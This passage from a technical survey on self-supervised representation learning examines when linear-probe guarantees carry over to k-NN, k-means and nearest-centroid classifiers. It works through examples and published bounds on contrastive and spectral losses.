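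### Changing the distances in trained networks

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this kind of change to networks trained as classifiers. Multiplying the last hidden layer's output by an invertible matrix and the final layer's weights by its inverse left every prediction the same. On small images of handwritten digits, the cosine similarity of two embeddings changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.72. Two sets of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours changed, although Cain describes the result as 28% of neighbours changing.

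The effect grew as the matrix stretched the space more unevenly. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of images. Cain did not count how many k-NN predictions changed, and a new neighbour can still have the right label.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to think that the matrix produced by training is far from arbitrary. It reports that networks trained from different random starting points have similar principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Because these directions dominate Euclidean distances, the distances between examples are similar too. The paper also cites the success of methods that use distances between a network's internal representations to compare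 or restyle images.

Their explanation is that training itself depends on scale. Gradient descent fits a linear model fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early or there are more weights than examples, the solution depends on the scale of each coordinate.

The same dependence affects linear probes trained in practice. Suppose a useful coordinate takes the values $\pm s$ and the labels are $\pm1$. A linear regression with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weight gives a score of size $s^2/(s^2+0.1)$, which is 0.91 for $s=1$ but only 0.09 for $s=0.1$. With few labelled examples, larger coordinates that happen to correlate with the labels can outweigh the useful one. This is why rescaling could shrink the apparent benefit of graph pretraining so much in the experiments of Copetti and colleagues, even though, by the lemma, the best probe stays equally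 good.

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that if an embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and the examples are linearly independent, no measure that is unchanged by multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix can distinguish it from any other such embedding. For example, an embedding could place each of 1,000 photographs on its own axis, at distance one from the origin. All pairs of photographs would then be equally far apart, so a nearest-neighbour rule would have no basis for choosing a neighbour. A linear probe could still reproduce any labels on those photographs, including random ones.

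### Normalised embeddings

Some losses leave the stretching undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied regularised linear models that learn embeddings, such as those used in recommendation, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). For some of these models, the cosine similarities between embeddings are not unique, because rescaling the coordinates leaves the predictions the same. In others, the choice of regularisation controls the similarities. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) describes the same problem for word vectors, where rescaling that does not affect the training objective can change scores on tests based on cosine similarity.

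*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, not cosine similarity. Forcing embeddings to have length one during training rules out most rescalings. Dividing them by their length after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length. For example, if an arbitrary stretch has turned $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.8 instead of 0, with or without the division.

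However, Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It assumes that only the item vectors in a recommendation model must have length one, leaving the user vectors free. Suppose every item lies at $(\pm0.71,\pm0.71)$. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps every item at length one but narrows the angle between $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ from 90 to 60 degrees. The user vectors can compensate for the change. Such a rescaling requires a special arrangement of items, and none exists for many items in general position.

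Bouhsine gives SimCLR as an example of a method that avoids the problem, since its loss uses normalised vectors. But those vectors come from a projection head, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during training, while probes and k-NN normally use the encoder's own output. If the head starts with a linear layer, one can multiply the encoder's output by an invertible matrix and that layer's weights by its inverse without changing the loss. A ResNet's outputs are non-negative, which rules out many matrices but still allows each coordinate to be rescaled separately, and the four-point example requires only this kind of rescaling.

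### Distances that the loss does determine

The spectral loss with no projection head constrains the representation much more. If $\gamma_k$ is strictly larger than $\gamma_{k+1}$, every minimiser has the same inner products, and therefore the same distances. Those distances may still not suit the task. In the six-crop example in the section on the augmentation graph, the third coordinate of an exact minimiser put a dog's head closer to a cat's head than to the dog's own tail.

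Extra dimensions can also hide clusters that are completely separate in the graph. The following example is calculated from the formula at the start of this section and is not a result of HaoChen and colleagues. Suppose the augmentation graph consists of ten equally common clusters with no edges between them, and the embedding has 1,000 dimensions. Ten eigenvalues then equal 1, one for each cluster. Suppose the other 990 equal 0.5.

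The first ten coordinates, in a suitable rotation, place each cluster at distance $\sqrt{10}$ from the origin along its own axis. They contribute nothing to distances within a cluster and $10+10=20$ to squared distances between clusters. Each of the other coordinates has an average square of 0.5 and averages zero within every cluster. It therefore adds $2\times0.5=1$ to the mean squared distance between two random points, wherever they are. The totals are

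$$\text{within a cluster: }990,\qquad\text{between clusters: }20+990=1010.$$

A linear probe can ignore the 990 coordinates and identify the cluster without error, but on average two points from different clusters are only 1% further apart than two from the same cluster.

But these averages do not tell us whether k-NN fails. Two graphs with exactly these eigenvalues give different answers:

- **Equal distances.** Each cluster has 100 possible crops. Half of the photographs can yield only one crop, and the rest can yield any crop from their cluster. Any two different crops from the same cluster are then at squared distance 1000, and any two from different clusters are at 1010. One labelled example per cluster is enough for a nearest-neighbour rule to make no errors.
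- **Varying distances.** Each photograph has 99 independent attributes, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and augmentation flips each attribute with probability 0.146. The squared distance between clusters is again exactly 1010, but within a cluster it is $990-10S$, where $S$ is the number of attributes on which the two points agree minus the number on which they differ. Its standard deviation is about 100. With one labelled example per cluster, a nearest-neighbour rule is right only 58% of the time. With five it is right almost 99% of the time, since it fails only if all five examples from the correct cluster are unusually far away.

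What matters for k-NN is the near end of the distribution of distances, which an average does not describe.

Given all possible data, the true clusters minimize the k-means objective for ten groups in both cases. No other ten groups can do better, because the ten largest eigenvalues limit how much of the average squared length any grouping can explain. But the true clusters account for only 9 of the 504 units of variance, and in a finite sample, chance patterns in the other coordinates can easily explain more than that.

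### Class means and the number of groups

The bound of Arora and colleagues limits distances in a different way, but also too weakly. Their Jensen step replaces individual embeddings with class means, so the bound covers only an embedding's inner products with those means. If we treat the ten clusters in the example with varying distances as ten classes, every embedding has an inner product of 10 with its own class mean and 0 with any other, so the mean classifier has zero hinge loss. But if we compare the embedding with one random member of its own class and one of another class, instead of with the two means, the member of the wrong class has the higher inner product 42% of the time.

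Under their assumptions, a very low contrastive loss would rule this out because every such reversal has a loss of at least 1, but the low classification loss that the theorem guarantees does not rule it out. Even zero loss on all contrasts between classes ensures only that inner products are in the right order. In the earlier zero-loss example, with one class at $(6,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and the other at $(0,6)$ and $(0,2)$, the point $(2,0)$ is 4 away from the other point in its class but only 2.83 away from $(0,2)$.

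K-means also runs without labels, so it has no information about which differences matter for a task. In the four-point example, a linear probe uses whichever coordinate predicts the labels, but k-means returns the same groups for every task, so its groups can match the labels of at most one task.

Even when the clusters are tight, this remains a problem if there are more clusters than classes. In the earlier example of terriers, poodles and cats, the ideal embedding maps the three clusters to perpendicular directions. If the clusters are equally common, each lies at a single point at distance $\sqrt3$ from the origin. K-means with two groups has to merge two clusters. Merging any two puts their points at squared distance 1.5 from the common centre. The mean squared distance to the assigned centre over the whole data set is therefore 1, whether k-means merges terriers with poodles or terriers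 with cats.

Ten unconnected clusters can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and in the ideal ten-dimensional embedding every split gives the same k-means objective value. This holds even if the clusters differ in size, because smaller clusters lie further from the origin. If the task divides the ten clusters into two classes, only one of the 511 splits is correct. Running k-means with ten groups avoids the tie, but deciding which groups belong to the same class then requires labels.

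### More labels help k-NN but not k-means

K-NN has trouble with badly scaled distances only when labels are limited. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied what happens as the number of labelled examples grows without limit. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input with embedding $x$ belongs to the first class. Any classifier that sees only the embedding has an error of at least

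$$R^*=\mathbb E\left[\min\left(\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\right)\right].$$

Cover and Hart proved that the error of the single-nearest-neighbour rule approaches

$$\mathbb E\left[2\,\eta(x)\left(1-\eta(x)\right)\right]\le2R^*(1-R^*).$$

With enough labelled examples, the nearest one lies so close to $x$ that it has nearly the same probability $\eta(x)$ of belonging to the first class. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two labels differ. Since they are drawn independently, this happens with probability about $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$. If $\eta(x)=0.9$, that is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the best possible rule.

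Cover and Hart's original result needed some regularity conditions, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two short proofs that cover all distributions in a finite-dimensional space. According to Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, Cover and Hart also showed that the error approaches $R^*$ itself if $k$ grows with the number of labels $n$ while $k/n$ goes to zero.

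Applying an invertible matrix to the embedding does not change these limits, because the matrix preserves all the information in the embedding and points that converge to $x$ still converge to its image after the map. Castelli notes in *ELEN E 6880 Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a Columbia University course page, that the choice of metric does not matter asymptotically, but a good choice can reduce the error with a finite training set.

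A linear guarantee therefore also limits the error of k-NN, given enough labels. If the best linear probe has an error of 2%, then $R^*$ is at most 2%, and with unlimited labels the single-nearest-neighbour error is at most $2\times0.02\times0.98\approx3.9\%$. The guarantee doesn't bound the number of labels needed to get close to that figure.

The number can be large. Extend the four-point example so that the two classes lie along parallel lines, 2 units apart and 500 units long, with labelled examples scattered at random along each. Ignoring the ends of the lines, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule is about

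| Labels per class | Error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 41% |
| 250 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.6% |

If we divide the long coordinate by 100, then 50 labels per class give almost no errors. The best linear probe makes no errors with or without this rescaling.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta explain such differences with a bound that holds for any number of labels. The $k$ nearest of $n$ labelled examples usually lie in a ball around the query that contains about $k/n$ of the data. Errors occur when balls of this size contain too much of the wrong class, and the bound is the probability of drawing a query where this happens, plus a small term. With 50 labels per class in the example, a ball that contains one hundredth of the data has a radius of 2.9 and reaches the other line. With 500 per class, the ball contains only a thousandth of the data and has a radius of 0.5. Multiplying every distance by the same number would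 change neither comparison, but stretching one coordinate changes which points the ball contains.

Self-supervised learning aims to work with few labels, so a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited labels is of little use. K-means lacks even that guarantee. More unlabelled data bring its groups closer to the best ones for the whole distribution, but in the example with two lines, the best two groups are the left and right halves of the picture, and each class is split equally between them.

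### When k-NN succeeds and a linear probe fails

Good distances don't guarantee a good linear probe, either. For example, four small, equally common clusters can sit at the corners of a square, with class A at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and class B at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the classes in this "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, but k-NN makes no errors once each cluster contains at least $k$ labelled examples.

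A linear rule with score $w^\top z+b$ gets at most 75% of the points right. The two class A corners are opposite each other, so their scores add up to $2b$, and the same is true of the two class B corners. If all four were right, $2b$ would have to be both positive and negative. Shifting all four corners by the same amount changes both sums equally, so the rule also gets at least one point wrong in every matching set of four points from clusters with the same shape.

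K-means with two groups does even worse. It pairs neighbouring corners because, with one point per corner, the squared distances to the group means then add up to 4, compared with 8 when corners are paired by class. Each group therefore contains half of each class. With four groups, k-means finds the clusters.

Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate lets a linear probe separate the classes, because the product is $+1$ at the corners of class A and $-1$ at those of class B. The four clusters now lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far apart, and a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two.

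Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues show in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) that this is the general pattern. They divide all inputs into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that augmentations treat as the same. A downstream task can give each equivalence class any label. The ideal encoder must allow a perfect probe for every such task, and any probe that fits a small labelled sample must generalise as well as possible in the worst case. For linear probes, they prove that an encoder is ideal if and only if three conditions hold:

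1. A linear classifier can identify the equivalence class from the embedding.
2. All inputs in an equivalence class have the same embedding.
3. The embeddings span at least $C-1$ dimensions, where $C$ is the number of equivalence classes.

The example has four equivalence classes: cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. In two dimensions, a linear classifier may identify all four classes but fail to separate one pair from the other, as when the classes lie at the corners of a square and each pair occupies opposite corners. Three dimensions are enough for every task that groups these four classes.

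The ideal representation is different for other probes. If the probe can compute any function, one dimension is enough, because the encoder can give each equivalence class its own number. A nearest-neighbour rule would also classify every input correctly on this embedding once every equivalence class had a labelled example. For an equivalence class without one, its prediction would depend on which labelled example happened to have the closest number.

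The theory of Dubois and colleagues suggests that pretraining should use the embedding the way the later classifier will. They tested this in 2022 with a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. For a probe with two hidden layers, an encoder pretrained with a matching head reached 47.5% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for an encoder pretrained for linear probes. Increasing the dimension of the embedding also helped linear probes more than nonlinear ones, as the theory predicts. Like most theories here, theirs assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation when it describes ideal encoders, and its nonlinear part covers neural-network probes, not k-NN.

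### Assuming the distances

Some methods that depend on distances assume that the embeddings already have the right geometry. *MaxSketch* (Tsikouras, Caramanis and Tzamos, 2026) counts the distinct objects in a stream of embeddings, such as the different people who pass a camera. It projects each embedding onto a fixed set of random directions and stores only the largest value seen in each direction. Repeated views of one object hardly change these maxima, but new objects tend to raise them.

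The proof assumes that all embeddings have length one and that each object has a centre, also of length one, with two properties:

- Every view of an object has an inner product of at least $1-\eta/2$ with the object's centre.
- The centres of different objects have inner products between $-\rho$ and $\rho$.

(This $\eta$ is a constant, unrelated to the class probability above.) Together these conditions ensure that two views of the same object are at most $2\sqrt\eta$ apart, and that views of different objects are at least $\sqrt{2-2\rho}-2\sqrt\eta$ apart. With $\eta=0.04$ and $\rho=0.1$, distances are at most 0.4 within an object and at least 0.94 between objects, so a nearest-neighbour rule could identify every object from one labelled view of each.

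A linear guarantee does not ensure these conditions. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe identifies the ten clusters perfectly, but after rescaling to length one, an embedding has an inner product of only 0.14 with the direction of its cluster's mean, while the first condition with $\eta=0.04$ requires 0.98. Tsikouras and colleagues state that their results need this geometry to exist but do not require the method to learn it. They justify the assumption by pointing to classifiers trained with labels, whose embeddings tend to gather tightly around nearly perpendicular class means by the end of training. They also report almost exact counts on CIFAR-10 with a frozen self-supervised encoder, although the theorem needs $\eta$ to be far smaller than 0.04 for an accurate count on a long stream.

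## Guarantees for the nearest class mean

The nearest-centroid classifier compares distances, like k-NN and k-means, but it is also linear, like a linear probe. Expanding the squared distance to each class mean $\mu_c$ gives a linear rule with the offset $-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$ for class $c$. The boundary between two classes is flat, lies halfway between their means and is perpendicular to the line joining them. Unlike the nearest-centroid classifier, a linear probe can tilt that boundary.

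When all class means have the same length, these offsets cancel, and the mean-classifier bounds from Arora and colleagues and from *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* also apply to the nearest-class-mean rule. If the lengths differ, the margin between two classes changes by half the difference in their squared lengths. For example, squared lengths of 0.9 and 0.8 add at most 0.05 to the hinge loss.

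The nearest-class-mean rule can fail even when a linear probe is perfect. Put class A at $(1,-2)$, $(1,-2)$ and $(1,13)$, and class B at $(-1,2)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-13)$. The sign of the first coordinate separates the classes. The class means are $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, so the squared distance from $(1,-2)$ is 25 to its own mean and 5 to the other. The rule misclassifies both points at $(1,-2)$ and, by symmetry, both at $(-1,2)$, so it gets four of the six points wrong, which is worse than guessing. The means have equal length, so the mean classifier makes the same four errors.

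### Inputs with similar views

*Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee directly for the nearest-class-mean rule. (The paper calls it a nearest neighbour classifier but defines it with class means.) The idea is that two photographs of dogs can differ greatly as wholes and still have nearly identical crops of the head. If the encoder maps all crops of a photograph to nearly the same point, those similar crops keep the representations of the two photographs close together.

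Let $A(x)$ be the set of views of $x$, meaning its possible augmentations and $x$ itself. The augmented distance between two inputs is the distance between their most similar views:

$$d_A(x,y)=\min\left\{\,\|u-v\|\;:\;u\in A(x),\;v\in A(y)\right\}.$$

The augmented distance is between images, not embeddings. An augmentation set is a $(\sigma,\delta)$-augmentation if every class has a main part that contains at least a share $\sigma$ of the class and whose inputs are all within augmented distance $\delta$ of each other. Huang and colleagues call this property the concentration of the augmented data, which is sharper when $\sigma$ is large and $\delta$ is small.

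The guarantee also depends on two properties of the encoder, alignment and divergence. Alignment means that the views of an input have similar embeddings, and $R_\varepsilon$ is the probability that an input has two views whose embeddings are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Divergence means that the class centres $\mu_k$ have small inner products with one another.

The theorem assumes that all embeddings have length $r$ and that the encoder is $L$-Lipschitz, so that moving the input by one unit moves the embedding by at most $L$. Let $p_{\min}$ be the frequency of the rarest class, and define

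$$\rho=2(1-\sigma)+\frac{R_\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}+\sigma\,\frac{L\delta+2\varepsilon}{r},\qquad \Delta_\mu=1-\min_k\frac{\|\mu_k\|^2}{r^2}.$$

If every two classes satisfy

$$\frac{\mu_\ell^\top\mu_k}{r^2}<1-\rho-\sqrt{2\rho}-\frac{\Delta_\mu}{2},$$

then the nearest-centroid classifier has an error of at most $(1-\sigma)+R_\varepsilon$.

The proof takes two well-aligned inputs $x_0$ and $x$ from the main part of one class, and lets $x_0^*$ and $x^*$ be their most similar views. The embeddings of $x_0$ and $x_0^*$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, those of $x_0^*$ and $x^*$ at most $L\delta$, and those of $x^*$ and any other view of $x$ at most $\varepsilon$. So the embedding of every view of $x$ lies within $L\delta+2\varepsilon$ of $f(x_0)$. For the rest of the class, the proof assumes the worst case, in which embeddings point in the opposite direction to $f(x_0)$. Averaging over the class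 gives $f(x_0)^\top\mu_\ell\ge r^2(1-\rho)$, which puts $f(x_0)$ within $r\sqrt{2\rho}$ of its class centre $\mu_\ell$. Its inner product with another centre $\mu_k$ can then exceed $\mu_\ell^\top\mu_k$ by at most $r^2\sqrt{2\rho}$, so the condition on the centres ensures that $x_0$ is assigned to the right class.

(The published algebra contains a slip. The steps of the proof give $2R_\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ in $\rho$, not $R_\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. With perfect alignment both are zero.)

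### A worked case

Suppose the main parts contain 99% of every class, $L\delta/r=0.02$, and alignment is perfect, so $\varepsilon=R_\varepsilon=0$. Then

$$\rho=0.02+0.99\times0.02=0.0398,\qquad 1-\rho-\sqrt{2\rho}\approx0.678.$$

The error is at most 1% if the scaled inner product of every pair of class centres is below $0.678-\Delta_\mu/2$. The proof also limits $\Delta_\mu$, because each centre has length at least $r(1-\rho)$. This makes $\Delta_\mu/2$ at most 0.039, so a scaled inner product below 0.639 is always sufficient. Centres of full length meet this condition if they are at least 51 degrees apart.

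The threshold falls quickly as $\rho$ grows, though, and reaches zero at $\rho\approx0.27$. With many classes, the inner products cannot all be much below zero, so the theorem applies only if the main part of each class contains at least 87% of it, even with $\delta=0$.

### What the theorem demands of the data

The Lipschitz condition is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose images of different classes have perpendicular embeddings, which are $\sqrt2\,r$ apart. With perfect alignment, every view of one image is embedded that far from every view of the other. If $L\delta/r=0.02$, the views must then be at least $(\sqrt2/0.02)\,\delta\approx71\delta$ apart in pixel space. Pixel distances would therefore already separate the main parts of the classes, and linking images whose closest views are within $\delta$ would recover them without an encoder. Huang and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ in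 their experiments, but not $L$.

Setting $\delta=0$ makes $L$ irrelevant, but then every two images in a main part must share an identical view. A chain of overlapping images, which is enough to connect images in the augmentation graph, does not meet this condition. In the six-crop example, leaving out the ambiguous animals, the largest group of dog photographs in which every two share a crop consists of the front and rear halves. This group contains two thirds of the dogs, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error below one third, even though the ideal two-dimensional spectral embedding maps all dog crops to a single point.

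Huang and colleagues also assume that images from different classes never share a view, but their proof doesn't use this assumption. Overlap between classes causes problems through the other conditions, because two well-aligned images that share a view have embeddings at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, whatever their classes. Concentration alone can be misleading for the same reason. Adding transformations never increases the augmented distance, and an augmentation that can turn any image into a blank square gives perfect concentration while forcing an aligned encoder to map every image to one point. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* describes the same danger when augmentation is too strong.

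Does pretraining deliver alignment and divergence? InfoNCE splits into an alignment term and a second term $\mathcal L_2$ that involves the negatives, and Huang and colleagues bound each ingredient by one of them. Neither bound is usable as a number. The bound on $R_\varepsilon$ multiplies the root of the alignment loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of continuous augmentation parameters. With four such parameters, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an embedding that moves by at most 1 when the parameters move by 1, the factor is about $6\times10^{15}$. For unit-length embeddings, the bound on divergence is

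$$\mu_k^\top\mu_\ell\le\log\left(\exp\frac{\mathcal L_2+\kappa}{p_kp_\ell}-e^{1-\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ and $\kappa\ge0$ shrinks as concentration and alignment improve. But $\mathcal L_2$ is never below $\log2$, and $p_kp_\ell$ is at most $\tfrac14$, so the right side is always above 2.5. The inner product of two vectors no longer than 1 cannot exceed 1 anyway. So divergence remains a condition to check with labels.

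The experiments show at least a correlation between sharper concentration and higher accuracy. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.8% with five kinds of transformation and 62.7% with cropping alone. Among the ten possible pairs of transformations, cropping with colour distortion had the sharpest concentration and the best accuracy. However, Huang and colleagues scored these encoders with k-NN, which the theorem does not cover.

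In *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Joshi and Mirzasoleiman (2023) extend the theorem to encoders trained on a subset of the data. They replace the distance between the most similar pair of views with the average distance over all pairs, and keep the images whose views are closest on average to those of the rest of their class. They could drop 20% of CIFAR-100 and 40% of TinyImageNet without lowering the accuracy of a linear classifier.

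### How close is contrastive learning to supervised learning?

A different line of work compares the contrastive loss with one that uses labels. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, derives a loss close to InfoNCE as an approximation to a supervised objective. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, bound the gap between two specific losses. One is the decoupled contrastive loss (DCL), which is InfoNCE without the positive pair in the denominator. The other, the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL), also removes every negative from the class of $x$. For $C$ classes of equal size and any encoder,

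$$0\le L_{\text{DCL}}-L_{\text{NSCL}}\le\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right).$$

The proof uses only the number of terms in the denominator and their range. A cosine similarity lies between $-1$ and $1$, so each term lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e$. The terms from the same class therefore add at most a fraction $e^2/(C-1)$ to the sum of the others. The bound on the gap is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000.

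These figures assume a temperature $\tau$ of 1. In general, $e^2$ becomes $e^{2/\tau}$. At $\tau=0.1$ that is about 485 million, and the bound for 100 classes rises to 15.4.

If an encoder can place every embedding freely in at least $C-1$ dimensions, minimising NSCL puts each class at a single point and spaces the points evenly, the same arrangement that Awasthi and colleagues found for same-label pairs. One labelled example per class would then be enough for a nearest-centroid classifier to make no errors on the training images.

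An encoder can have a low contrastive loss without being close to this arrangement. For example, an encoder could give each training photograph its own random point on the unit sphere in 128 dimensions, regardless of class. With 100 classes and temperature 1, its NSCL would be only about 0.014 above the minimum, and its DCL would be about 0.003 below that of the ideal class arrangement. Yet class means computed from some of the photographs would hardly help classify the others.

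The bound on the gap also holds for every labelling with the same class sizes, including a random one. Luthra and colleagues present this as a strength because the result requires no assumptions about the data. But the bound therefore cannot explain why an encoder groups images of dogs together. The explanation has to come from the augmentations, the architecture or the training procedure, as in the shuffling argument of Saunshi and colleagues.

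Luthra and colleagues point out that close losses do not guarantee similar embeddings. With 100 labels per class on CIFAR-100, their nearest-centroid classifier scored 57.3% on the encoder trained with DCL and 70.8% on the one trained with NSCL.

### Do the embeddings stay close?

In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) studied that question by training pairs of encoders, one with each loss, from the same starting weights with the same batches and augmentations. The weights diverged during training, but the cosine similarities between images stayed much closer. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the two encoders had a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.87, where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. CKA was only 0.043 between the contrastive encoder and one trained to pull all images of a class together.

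Luthra and colleagues bound the difference between the two similarity matrices, and the bound gets smaller with more classes and higher temperature. Their theorem describes a simplified process that updates the similarities directly, and they argue separately that this process tracks ordinary training. In the experiments, agreement also rose with the number of classes and the temperature, but it declined when training went on much longer. They acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous after a few epochs of large-scale training, because it grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates.

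On Tiny-ImageNet, where the two losses produced similar embeddings, the nearest-centroid classifier scored 40.6% with the contrastive loss and 40.8% with NSCL. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where it scored 54.6% with the contrastive loss and 60.1% with NSCL. Like the bound on the losses, this theorem doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so it would give the same bound for an encoder trained on random labels in equal-sized classes.

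### Few labels and variance in the right direction

Given an encoder, how many labels does the rule need? The answer depends on how far each class spreads compared with the distance between class means. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$, and let $v_i$ be the mean squared distance of class $i$ from its own mean. Older few-shot bounds use

$$V_{ij}=\frac{v_i+v_j}{d_{ij}^2},$$

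which counts variance in every direction. But only movement along the line between two means can carry a point across the boundary between them. Luthra, Yang and Galanti therefore introduced a directional version, $\tilde V_{ij}$, which is the variance of class $i$ along that line divided by $d_{ij}^2$.

If the class means are known exactly, the error follows from a one-dimensional argument. A point of class $i$ goes to class $j$ when it moves at least $d_{ij}/2$ towards $\mu_j$. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a variable with a given variance exceeds its mean by that much, and gives

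$$\Pr(i\to j)\le\frac{4\tilde V_{ij}}{1+4\tilde V_{ij}}\le4\tilde V_{ij}.$$

In the six-point example, $\tilde V=1.125$ and the first bound is 0.82, while the true error is 0.67. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) shows that no constant smaller than 4 works for all distributions. The bound is loose for well-behaved distributions. With $\tilde V=0.03$ it is about 11%, while the error for a normal distribution would be 0.2%.

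In practice, the means come from $m$ labelled examples per class. The 2025 paper states a bound whose correction falls as $1/m$, but its proof divides the variance of an average of $m$ examples by $m^2$ instead of $m$. The 2026 paper restates that bound with terms in $1/\sqrt m$ and proves a sharper one for $m\ge10$. For two classes of equal variance, the new bound on the error is

$$4\tilde V+\left(\sqrt{\frac{4V^2+V}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac Vm}+\sqrt{\frac{\Theta+2(m-1)V^2}{m^3}}\right)^2,$$

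where $\Theta$ measures how heavy the tails are and $\tilde V$ is the average over the two classes. The total variance $V$ still matters, because it makes the estimated means unreliable, but its effect disappears as $m$ grows. With $\tilde V=0.03$, $V=1$ and $\Theta=0.5$, the two bounds are as follows.

| Labels per class | 2025 bound, as restated | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.70 | 1.46 |
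| 100 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5, so the older bound is uninformative here even with 500 labels per class. The new bound becomes informative somewhere between 10 and 100 labels per class.

These bounds explain something only if pretraining makes $\tilde V$ small. Luthra and colleagues report that $\tilde V$ fell to between about 0.03 and 0.125 for four methods trained on mini-ImageNet, while $V$ fell only modestly. At the upper end of that range, $4\tilde V$ alone is 0.5. The theorem also sums the errors over all wrong classes, so for 100 classes the average $\tilde V$ must be below 0.0025 for the leading term to stay under 1. The theorem does not explain why pretraining reduces $\tilde V$.

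### Class radius in dense features

For tasks such as segmentation, an encoder produces a dense representation, with one embedding for each patch of the image. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* that longer pretraining can make these embeddings worse for segmentation even while image classification improves. To detect this without labels, they started from the nearest-centroid rule, which classifies a patch correctly if its embedding is closer to its own class mean than to any other class mean.

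Replacing the missing labels with k-means groups makes this test meaningless. K-means assigns every point to its nearest centre, so the estimated accuracy is always 100%. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each patch's distance to the nearest other class mean, $D(z)$, with a radius for its whole class. If the embeddings in each class are sub-Gaussian, the error is at most

$$\delta+\Pr\left(D(z)-\sum_i s_i<C_\delta\right)$$

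for any $\delta>0$. Here $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the standard deviations of the patch's class along its principal directions, and $C_\delta$ is a margin that depends on $\delta$ and the sample size.

The sum of standard deviations is much larger than the typical distance between a point and its class mean. For a class with the same standard deviation $s$ in each of 768 dimensions, the sum is $768s$, while a typical point is only about $28s$ from the mean. The class means would have to be more than $760s$ apart for the bound to help. By the directional argument, means $10s$ apart are enough to limit the error between two classes to 4%, because that argument leaves out variance that the decomposition counts.

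The theorem works better as a guide for choosing models. Dai and colleagues compute the radius and the distance from k-means groups and combine them with a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings effectively use. Choosing among saved versions of the encoder by this score raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions in segmentation by 3.0 points, averaged over sixteen methods and four benchmarks. K-means is used here only to compute the score, and the theorem does not bound its clustering error.

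### Why k-NN and k-means are not covered

Neither the nearest-centroid classifier's error nor k-NN's bounds the other. Averages cancel differences between individual points, and k-NN has no such averaging. In the earlier example with two parallel lines, 2 units apart and 500 units long, $\tilde V$ is zero and the nearest-centroid classifier makes no errors if it has the true means. With 500 labels per class, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 1.6%, but the estimated class means typically differ by several units along the lines. This makes the nearest-centroid boundary nearly perpendicular to the lines, so the classifier gets nearly half the points wrong.

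Nearest class mean and $k$-nearest neighbours are the same rule when $k=1$ and each class has one labelled example. The 2026 theorem does not cover this case because it requires at least ten examples per class. Older bounds based on the total variance $V$ do cover it, but they require $V$ to be small, and it is often still large after self-supervised pretraining.

Huang and colleagues come closest to a result for k-NN, since their proof shows that any two well-aligned inputs in the main part of a class have embeddings within $L\delta+2\varepsilon$ of each other. But the embeddings of the remaining inputs can lie anywhere. A few of them hardly move a class mean, whereas a single one next to a query can determine a nearest-neighbour prediction.

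These theorems do not carry over directly to k-means because they all use labels to define the class means. If the nearest-centroid classifier makes no errors, the usual k-means algorithm would stop at once when started from the true means, because each point is already grouped with its closest centre. But those means can't be computed without labels, and the true classes may not minimise the k-means objective. In the four-point rectangle, for example, they do not, even though the nearest-centroid classifier is perfect.

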